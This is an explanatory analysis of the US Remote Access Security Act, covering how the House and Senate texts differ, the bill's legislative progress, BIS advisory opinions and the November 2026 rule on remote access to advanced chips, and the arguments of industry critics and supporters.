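# How industry and policy analysts received Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act

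## What the bill would change and how far it has got

The Remote Access Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would let the Commerce Department require licences when foreigners use export-controlled technology over a network instead of buying it. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683, and the House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has not passed it. Lawler and the other sponsors are mainly concerned with the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. US rules stop Chinese firms from buying the best of these chips but have not stopped them from renting them.

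### What the 2018 law covers

The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the US government control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within the same foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Control List, part of the EAR, specifies items that need a licence for some destinations, including advanced AI chips. The EAR also cover many goods that are not on the list, such as most low-technology consumer products, which can usually be shipped without a licence.

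Cloud computing fits none of the three movements, because the chips stay where they are and only data and results cross the border. A seller needs a licence to ship a cluster of advanced chips to a company in Shanghai. But the company could instead rent the same chips in a data centre outside China, which is the example in the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the press release for the Senate version of the bill. The rental generally needed no licence until a BIS rule of November 2026 began to require licences for chips in some data centres with Chinese customers. Cloud companies have built their compliance work on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. BIS advisory opinions supported this understanding, which is nearly twenty years old according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access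 Security Act*.

Providers sell cloud services at three levels. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent machines and run whatever software they like on them. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds a managed environment for building software or training models. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as a chatbot that opens in a browser. All three may use the same AI chip, so a law that covers only rented machines is much narrower than one that covers everything online.

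### The House text

H.R. 2683, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would change ten sections of ECRA. The main substantive change is a new definition. Most of the other changes simply add remote access where the law now refers to exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

The bill would define remote access as access by "a foreign person" to any item under US jurisdiction, from somewhere other than where the item is, over "a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The access may be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", so carelessness is enough, although a closing sentence keeps the higher standard for criminal convictions. Access counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

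Access counts as "remote access" only if the Secretary has made a finding of risk about the item. Without that condition, the definition would cover a Canadian engineer in Toronto who logs in to an American server and, on its face, a foreign student in Boston who uses a machine in Virginia. The draft for introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), required no finding of risk and let the Secretary extend the definition by regulation to "any other form of access". By September 2025 the bill required the finding and no longer contained the open-ended clause.

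Once a finding exists, BIS could use the tools it already has for shipments. It could prohibit unauthorised access, require licences and attach conditions to them. It could also notify a single company that it needs a licence, without writing a general rule. Several of the amended sections cover providing access as well as obtaining it, so the cloud company, and not only its customer, could have to seek a licence. BIS could bring cases against both US and non-US parties, according to *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a note on the bill by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

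The bill would change which conduct can be penalised under ECRA, but not the size of the penalties. A wilful violation already carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and lesser violations carry civil fines. The government can now bar offenders from exporting, and under the bill it could also bar them from using controlled items remotely or giving others remote access to them.

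The House text names no chips or countries, sets no threshold of computing power or conditions for a licence, and does not require know-your-customer checks, the steps a provider takes to establish who is renting and for what. BIS would have to write all of that afterwards, so passage alone would not stop any Chinese firm from renting any chip. Commerce would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed of any rule it planned, including the risk, how the rule would address it, and the likely effect on the economy, but the committees could not veto the rule.

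### The Senate text

Senators Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, on 17 December 2025, with Tom Cotton and Chris Coons as cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) has the same title and basic plan as the House bill but is much narrower. In some respects it is closer to the earlier H.R. 8152, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024).

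| | H.R. 8152 (2024) | House text (2026) | Senate text (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Foreign persons "of concern": those tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Which items | Commerce Control List | Anything under US jurisdiction | Commerce Control List |
| Which services | Any network connection | Any network connection | Infrastructure services (IaaS) only |
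| Where the user is | Away from the item | Away from the item | Away from the item and outside the United States |
| Risk | Use "may pose" a serious risk | Secretary determines that use "could pose" a serious risk | Secretary determines that use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Senate version would not cover the engineer in Toronto or the student in Boston. It would still cover a Singapore subsidiary with a parent company in Beijing, because its definition of a person of concern follows ownership up to the ultimate parent. It defines the services it covers using the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of IaaS, so a Chinese company that uses a finished chatbot would be outside the law even if the chatbot runs on controlled chips.

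The change of verb in the risk test may matter as much as any of this. "Could pose" allows the Secretary to act on a forecast, while "has demonstrated" seems to require Commerce to point to something that has already happened. The Senate text gives examples of what would qualify: training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build, carries out automated cyberattacks or evades human control; using tools designed for offensive cyber operations; and conducting surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The examples follow the words "such as", so other activities could also qualify. H.R. 8152 had a similar list that included quantum computers and hacking tools but not surveillance.

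S. 3519 also has a reporting requirement that the House text lacks. Commerce would have to hold a public roundtable with industry and then, within a year of enactment, publish an assessment of how the law was working, including how to lower compliance costs and speed up licence decisions.

### Passage through the House

H.R. 8152 passed the House on 9 September 2024. The next day the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, where it stayed until that Congress ended. Lawler introduced the current bill on 7 April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the same month by 51 votes to 0.

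The full House took up the bill nine months later under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Lawler said the bill would close "a major loophole" by giving Commerce the authority to regulate remote access. Controls on physical exports do not apply to such access, he said, so the Chinese Communist Party "can access our tech through the cloud". Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, summarized the principle as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

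All four members who spoke supported the bill. The only criticism came from Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, who faulted President Trump for rescinding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that dealt with remote use of US chips, without replacing it. Amo also said the bill "demands that the administration act", but that demand is hard to find in the text. Access counts as remote access under the bill only after the Secretary has found that it poses a risk, and the bill sets no deadline for that finding.

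Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and a cosponsor, told the House that the bill defines remote access as access by persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The bill before the House had no such limit, but nobody corrected him. He was giving the Senate's definition, and parts of his speech match the press release from Senator Dave McCormick's office almost word for word. Lawler and Baumgartner both hoped for a unanimous vote, but 22 members voted no, and none of them had given reasons in the debate.

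### Where it stands in December 2026

In June 2026 the *Remote Access Security Act* page on PolicySoup, a bill-tracking site, still listed the companion bill, S. 3519, as being before the Senate Banking Committee, with no hearings, meetings or reports. The committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls on 3 December, but not in a hearing on this bill.

The other route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members with stalled bills try to attach them to it. Lawler has tried twice. His first attempt was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 2 September 2025, which already had the definition that the House later passed. It evidently failed, since the House voted on the same language as a separate bill four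 months later. Lawler offered the text again on 17 June 2026, for the fiscal 2027 act, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its version of that act on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

By then three other chip bills had moved ahead of the Remote Access Security Act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, listed them in July in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies track chips abroad, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three. They nevertheless gained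 an important backer on 3 December, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Lawler's bill is not one of the three, but they may include part of what it was meant to do. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act now also covers Chinese AI firms that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, in language that McCormick backed. Banks has described export-control legislation from McCormick as "baked into" the Senate's defence bill (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Neither report names the Remote Access Security Act or identifies the language as that of S. 3519, and on 4 December the negotiators had not released the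 final text. It could contain the Senate definition or a narrower provision about AI chips alone, and the difference would be large for cloud companies.

As of 7 December the Senate had not passed the defence bill. Bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the defence bill leaves out remote access, Lawler will have to reintroduce his bill in the next Congress, as he did in 2025.

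Outside Congress, the advocacy organisation FDD Action endorsed the House and Senate bills in June 2026 in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*. In August, the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action campaigned for the three chip bills in the defence package. Lawler's bill was not one of the three.

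## Whether the Commerce Department needed a new law

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act have described its legal effect in three ways, sometimes within the same document. Some say BIS can already regulate rented computing and the bill would remove any doubt. Others say BIS has no such power until Congress grants it. Some write as if the bill itself would stop Chinese firms from renting American chips.

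Even the bill's backers in Congress disagree about whether Commerce already had the power to regulate remote access. Senator McCormick has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains an AI model remotely on American chips. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear" that export law covers cloud computing, which sounds more like confirming a power than creating one. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) quotes both statements. In November 2026 BIS tested the question in practice by starting to regulate rented chips under existing law.

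### Why renting a computer was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to selling computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything to the customer. The provider makes an export only if it also sends the customer controlled software or technical information. If the customer produces controlled data on the rented machines and sends it abroad, the provider is not the exporter. The provider also does not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

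Despite that answer, a US provider still needed a licence if it knew its service would directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable.

An older provision, License Exception APP, let companies export some computers without a licence but barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. BIS was therefore already restricting remote use in 2009, by attaching conditions to the export of the machine. It decided that these conditions could not work in a cloud where a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which.

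In a second opinion, in 2011, BIS concluded that providers do not need export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, noted that the first two opinions covered a limited range of situations and left the burden of compliance on the customer. The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), applied the same reasoning to finished software. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends data in and gets results back, but the program stays where it is, so no software is exported. Export Law Blog, in *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, pointed out that this is odd, because the customer uses the program exactly as if it were on his own hard drive.

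Both sides tend to treat these opinions as stronger evidence about the law than they are. Each answered one company's letter about one set of facts, and all three predate ECRA and interpret regulations that BIS can rewrite. They show that BIS had chosen not to treat rented computing as an export, not that Congress had forbidden it to. On the other hand, when Congress wrote ECRA, it still named only exports, reexports and in-country transfers. ECRA also lets BIS take other actions necessary to carry out the law, but it is hard to see how such a clause could add a fourth category.

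By 2025, according to Baker McKenzie, BIS had already warned that giving Chinese customers access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning relied on existing rules about dangerous uses, so it did not cover ordinary commercial rentals.

### What supporters said the bill would do

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, stated the supporters' case most precisely in a letter to Senate leaders on 20 February. People from the Council on Foreign Relations, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network also signed it. The signatories wrote that ECRA "does not explicitly authorize" BIS to regulate remote access to chips, a phrase that leaves room for an implied power. They said the bill would extend existing authority and create no new restrictions. Their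 main example was Tencent, which could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They cited a Barron's report that Tencent had secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The arrangement was legal because Tencent did not own the chips.

A second coalition letter concerns an earlier bill, H.R. 8152. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024) is dated 18 September 2024, nine days after the House passed that bill. Its signatories, who included people from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Progress, described the bill as "narrow and targeted authority" to fill a gap in BIS's powers. That description was fair for H.R. 8152, which was limited to the Commerce Control List, but it does not fit the broader House text of 2026.

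FDD Action claimed more in its June 2026 endorsement. It repeated McCormick's point that BIS has no authority to require a licence, and said that because of the bill, foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" technology they are barred from buying. It also said closing the gap would require measures including customer checks by cloud providers and a prohibition on access, neither of which is in the bill.

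The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, said in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that BIS "does not interpret its authorities" as covering cloud services and that the bill would "clarify" those authorities. On this reading, the obstacle was BIS's own interpretation of the law, which it could have changed without Congress, though at the risk of a dispute over whether ECRA allowed the change.

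Export-control lawyers mostly thought the bill would grant a new power, and all agreed that it would restrict nothing by itself. Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), wrote that nobody could judge how much of the loophole the bill would close until BIS had issued regulations. Latham & Watkins added that those regulations could extend well beyond AI chips or cover only certain users and uses. Baker McKenzie took the bill's required finding of risk to suggest that some cloud services might not be restricted at all.

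### What BIS did without the bill

Three days after the House vote, BIS showed that it could regulate some remote access by controlling hardware. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. In return, exporters had to accept conditions on who would use the chips over a network.

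An exporter seeking a licence to ship chips to China must give BIS a list of intended remote customers for rented machines who are based in, or whose ultimate parent company is based in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. It must also describe how the buyer will screen out military and other prohibited users. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS imposed these conditions under ECRA, without a new law. But they apply only to companies seeking such a licence, and the Tencent arrangement in Japan did not involve shipping chips to China.

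BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that it applied at once, with comments accepted afterwards until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

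The rule requires a licence for the chips, depending on whom they will serve, but does not classify computing power itself as an export. For example, a supplier shipping advanced chips to a data centre in Japan needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (countries under US arms embargoes, including China). BIS reviews applications case by case. Chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site displays, are exempt.

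This test depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not where the data centre is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly described the new restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. A separate part of the rule does depend on location. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts US-headquartered companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

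"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. If Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips are B200s, the total TPP of that one arrangement is 45 times the threshold.

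Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, so operators cannot stay under the limit simply by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS now counts pooled machines together, although in 2009 it gave pooling as its reason for not applying its limits on remote use. How to count customers is less clear. Morrison Foerster measure the threshold by what a data centre provides to Chinese-headquartered companies in general, which suggests that ten customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed it. BIS's summary refers to computing provided to "an entity", which could mean that each customer counts separately.

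The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre abroad starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

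### What the rule leaves for the bill

Since November it has been hard to argue that BIS lacked any authority over rented chips, because it had enough to write a rule that covers the Tencent case. But the rule applies only where BIS can identify an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which is easier in some cases than in others.

Existing law applies more easily to new chips for a data centre abroad than to chips already installed there, because someone has to ship the new ones. A change of use alone can count as an in-country transfer, so BIS can argue that a data centre in Japan makes such a transfer when it takes on a large Chinese customer. The argument has to rest on the change of use, because a customer in Shanghai is not a user within Japan. This stretches the reasoning of 2009, but the law can be read to allow it.

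The argument is much weaker for a data centre that was serving the same Chinese customer before the rule existed. The chips have not moved, and neither their use nor their user has changed. BIS still says that the operator must obtain a licence. The consequence it names for not doing so is trouble with future exports, which may mean it doubts it could penalise the operator for simply continuing. Morrison Foerster call the rule's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The bill would remove the difficulty by letting BIS require a licence for the access itself, regardless of when the chips arrived.

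Data centres inside the United States are the largest gap. The rule's summary refers to "overseas" data centres, but its description of the licence requirement uses the phrase "wherever located". The second phrase probably adds little, because a sale from a US supplier to a data centre in Virginia is not an export or a reexport, and an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country. So a company in Shanghai can apparently still rent any number of chips in Virginia, unless one of the older rules about weapons or military uses applies. Both the House and the Senate texts would let BIS require a licence for such rentals, a power it does not seem to have now.

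The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The new requirement does not cover computing below the threshold, or remote use of controlled products other than advanced chips and the software and technology that go with them. The rule makes those who supply, hold or transfer the chips responsible for getting a licence, whereas the House text would also let BIS pursue customers who obtain access without permission.

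Commerce has tried at least once to go further with its existing powers, with confusing results. IAPS describes a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on rules about military-intelligence users and defined export as sending or taking the model out of the country. Anthropic shut off access to the models, even though customers who use a hosted model do not receive a copy of it and, under the 2014 opinion, such use is not an export of software. IAPS could not tell whether the letter was meant to cover this kind of use, or whether current law would allow it to. The House text would let the government control such use once the Secretary had made a finding of risk. The Senate text would not, because it covers only rented machines.

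The bill would protect BIS's legal position if a data-centre operator challenged a control in court, but it would do less to make the controls last. It only permits controls, so it would not oblige a later Secretary to keep them. BIS could still withdraw the November rule as it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025, said in May 2025 it would rescind, and never enforced.

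On the day BIS filed the rule, Moolenaar welcomed it as "an important step". His statement, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), did not mention further legislation. McCormick has continued to seek a statute through the defence bill, but the language that Faisal reported concerns overseas data centres, which BIS has already addressed. If Congress enacts that language, BIS will have a firmer legal basis for the November rule, but Chinese firms will still be able to rent chips in data centres in the United States.

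## How widely the bill reaches and what it would cost US cloud providers

Depending on its final wording, the Remote Access Security Act could give BIS power over little more than rented AI chips, or over almost any American technology that foreigners use online. Much of the industry's published criticism is about how widely the bill could reach. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked Congress for more specific wording. A senior executive at the cloud company Oracle argued that even the narrower Senate text would give much of the world market to Huawei.

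### Items, services, customers and fault

IAPS treats which items the bill covers and which cloud services it covers as separate decisions for Congress. The narrowest option for items is to cover only AI chips, most of which BIS classifies under 3A090. The Senate chose the whole Commerce Control List, and the House went further by including everything under the EAR.

A bill confined to AI chips would not affect most cloud business. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, that streaming, storage and everyday business software do not need such chips. IAPS nevertheless recommends that the bill keep covering the whole Commerce Control List. The list includes some chip-design software, and the Senate text gives hacking tools and spyware as examples of risk, so a bill about AI chips alone would miss things its sponsors care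 about. The list also limits the bill less than it appears to, because BIS writes it and can add to it.

Limiting the bill to Chinese customers would require providers to identify them, which can be hard when a customer uses shell companies. But Tan expects covering all foreigners to lead to lost revenue and friction with other governments. The House text covers all foreigners, although BIS could still write rules for Chinese customers only.

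The two texts also differ on fault. The House definition requires access to be at least negligent, which Freshfields reads as negligence about the item being used remotely. The drafting is odd because "negligent" describes the foreign person's access, not the provider's conduct. The Senate text has no such wording. Because BIS can generally impose civil fines for export violations without proving fault, a careful provider might be safer under the House text.

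### One customer under three texts

Suppose a software company in Singapore has a parent in Beijing and uses a data centre in Malaysia full of advanced AI chips. It first rents bare machines to train a model, then moves the training to a managed platform. Finally, it stops training and sends queries to a finished American model that runs on the same chips.

IAPS proposes changing one definition in the Senate text to add platform services, including "machine learning as a service or comparable managed services" that let a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. The table assumes that the Secretary of Commerce has already made the risk finding that each version requires.

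| What the Singapore company does | Could BIS require a licence under the House text? | Under the Senate text? | Under IAPS's redraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents bare machines (IaaS) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trains on a managed platform (PaaS) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Queries a finished model (SaaS) | Yes | No | Probably not |

The second row shows IAPS's main reason for the redraft. The company could train the same model on the same chips but fall outside the Senate text by choosing a more convenient product. Providers would also have an incentive to add management software to a cluster and sell it as a platform. The Senate text's definition of cloud infrastructure also leaves out finished services, although spyware and hacking tools, which the text gives as examples, are often sold that way.

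The answer in the last row is only "probably not" because IAPS's redraft uses the word "operate." IAPS intends to exclude finished software, but a managed service that lets customers choose and run a model does enable them to operate one. BIS could argue that the same is true of some services that only answer queries. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting or defining "operate."

The last row matters most for AI developers. If the bill covers software services, as the House text does, BIS could treat the model as the item that the customer reaches remotely. IAPS warns that this would in effect let BIS control access to American AI models, and again cites the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The military-intelligence rules behind that letter set no technical thresholds for models, so the letter did not specify which layer of the model the government wanted to control.

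IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to spell out what BIS may and may not control, so that officials rely less on rules that fit AI models badly. It does not conclude that Congress should leave software services out permanently. Keeping to the Commerce Control List would help only a little, because although BIS has never enforced the list entry it created for certain closed models, it could still regulate a software service through the chips it runs on, which are on the list.

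### What the trade association asked for

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress on 8 September 2025 on behalf of 80 member companies. In the letter, which also criticised two other chip bills, ITI (2025) warned that the Remote Access Security Act could make US companies less competitive, but it did not estimate lost sales. At a minimum, ITI wanted Congress to refine the bill so that the new requirements would work in the main areas of concern, such as computing power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity.

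ITI saw "some improvements" in McCormick and Wyden's version but asked for greater specificity. The senators had offered that version as an amendment to the defence bill and did not introduce S. 3519 until December, so ITI's praise was not support for S. 3519. ITI also backed a proposed $122 million budget increase for BIS to help it enforce existing controls.

The letter gives the members' collective opinion, "not the position of any one company". Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google do not appear to have taken public positions on the bill, and it is unclear whether the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, has taken one. Tan reports Nvidia's view that broad access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology, but that is not a position on the bill.

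### Oracle's case against the Senate text

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of Oracle, made the fullest case against the bill in *How we win* (Glueck, 2026), published on 3 June. He describes AI as a contest of scale, in which companies and governments are choosing suppliers now and will find it expensive to switch later. Export controls rest on the assumption that buyers have few alternatives, he argues, but Huawei and DeepSeek already exist, and "good enough" technology can win a market. He says US cloud companies also need revenue from abroad to pay for new data centres. If they cannot serve part of the world, Chinese companies will, as Huawei did in 5G with low prices and state finance.

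Glueck accepts restrictions on hostile countries' militaries and intelligence services, on sanctioned organisations and on smuggling networks, but wants controls to stop there. He says S. 3519 goes much further and "prohibits" all cloud services to all Chinese customers.

The published text of S. 3519 would only let BIS require licences for infrastructure services to people "of concern"; it prohibits nothing by itself. Senator Dave McCormick's office likewise says Commerce "can require a license".

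Glueck names S. 3519 but gives no date or section numbers. Several of his complaints match phrases in the December 2025 text, which appears to be the only published Senate version, so he was probably reading that text or something close to it. He may instead have seen an unpublished draft, since the Senate Banking Committee was still considering whether to amend and vote on a package of bills that included S. 3519 when David Feith, a former National Security Council official, testified on 11 June (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

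Glueck's complaint about location is half right. He says the bill would prohibit business with a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates but permit it with the same customer in Shenzhen or in Ashburn, Virginia. He is right about Ashburn, because the Senate text excludes people inside the United States. A Chinese-owned company's staff there could rent machines that their colleagues in Singapore might need a licence to use. But the text doesn't exempt a customer in Shenzhen who rents machines in Malaysia, since that customer is outside the United States and away from the machines, just like the one in Singapore. If Glueck means a customer in Shenzhen who uses machines in Shenzhen, that may not count as remote access, but the same would apply to a customer in Singapore who uses machines in Singapore.

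He is also right that the bill could affect customers in Britain and Germany, because the Senate text follows ownership up to the ultimate parent company. Ownership tests have caused diplomatic problems before. When the United States extended export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China responded with broad restrictions on rare earths, though Tan notes that US tariffs also contributed. Both sides later suspended the measures.

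Glueck claims that the bill would prohibit business with any customer that "merely employs a Chinese national". No clause does this, but the claim has some basis in the Senate definition, which includes "a person subject to the jurisdiction of" the Chinese government. That might describe a Chinese citizen who works as an engineer for a German carmaker. If the engineer logs in to rented machines from Munich, this could count as access by a person of concern, even though the carmaker is not one. A cloud provider usually knows which company is paying but not the citizenship of everyone who logs in. Congress could remove the problem by limiting the clause to people located in the four countries or acting for their governments.

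The bill repeals none of the existing controls on dangerous users and uses, although he says it abandons them. He is correct that it mentions neither AI chips nor amounts of computing power, so BIS would set any thresholds.

Glueck also says the bill would lock US companies out of "somewhere between 30 to 45 percent of the global market". He gives sources for three other points but not for this figure, and he does not define the market or explain his method. If he means AI computing, a rough check suggests the figure is much too high. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which it treats as a minimum. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that US production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. Even if a B300 counts as only two H100s, the rented computing is less than 5% of one year's production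 and would have to be about six times as large to reach 30%. Glueck may have included future demand or all cloud services, but the figure would then depend on assumptions he has not published.

Oracle has a direct commercial interest in the bill. Before the essay, it had worked for several years with TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to protect American users' data. The two companies spent billions of dollars on that work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

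A deal reported four months after the essay matches the bill much more closely. Oracle had reportedly agreed to let Tencent use about 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asian data centres for $7 billion over five years (Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*). That is about $1.60 per chip per hour. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, noted that neither company said which chips they were.

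By 4 November Oracle had cancelled the deal under pressure from the Trump administration, according to a Financial Times report described in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Later events cannot prove why Glueck wrote the essay in June, but they suggest how much money is at stake. They also show that a provider can lose a contract of this size without the bill. The cancellation came before BIS's November 2026 rule took effect.

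### Whether customers would move to Huawei

Glueck and Feith disagree about how good the Chinese alternatives are. Glueck puts competitors to the US "perhaps a product cycle or two behind at best". Feith told the Senate committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

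Quantity may matter even more. The estimate Feith cites puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or about 1% to 2% of the US figure. A Chinese company that lost its rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia would therefore struggle to replace them with Huawei's. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) quotes a Tencent vice president who called limited chips and computing resources the most severe problem the company had faced in developing AI.

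Non-Chinese customers could also leave. Tan reports a concern that customer checks would raise costs for foreign-owned data centres and lead them to buy fewer American chips. He accepts that Chinese suppliers have few chips to export now, but notes that Southeast Asia's market for shared data-centre space is likely to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If Chinese production catches up in that time, the region's data centres will have a viable alternative to American chips.

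Glueck's comparison with 5G has the same weakness. Huawei could undercut its telecommunications rivals because it had equipment to sell, but it cannot do the same in AI computing until it makes many more chips. His warning is therefore weak for now, though it could become stronger later.

Glueck defines success as the United States having the largest possible share of the world's AI infrastructure. Feith, who was answering industry arguments in general and did not name Oracle, also wants American companies to dominate, but asks in which markets. He argues that selling more American chips into China could help Chinese companies train better models and build stronger cloud platforms, which they would then sell in third countries. Tan reports a similar argument that rented computing could help Chinese developers match American models sooner and take customers from the companies that make them.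 If so, rentals that earn money for Oracle could reduce American AI developers' sales.

Supporters also answer Glueck's complaint that the bill ignores whether a Chinese customer's business is harmless. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts, which found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. This makes it risky to assume that a private company does no military work, although it does not measure what share of private companies supply the military. The group also cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions, used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. Glueck would keep restrictions on sanctioned companies, but those restrictions did not stop iFlytek from renting the chips.

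### The work for providers

Cloud companies would face some costs before BIS wrote any rule. Latham & Watkins advises providers to screen their current customers and suppliers, add protections to new contracts, and consider tracking users more closely through location checks and access logs. It also advises companies that rent machines to plan for losing access while a licence application is pending. Scott Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, expects providers to need records of individual transactions and stronger checks on customers. Neither firm estimates how much this work would cost.

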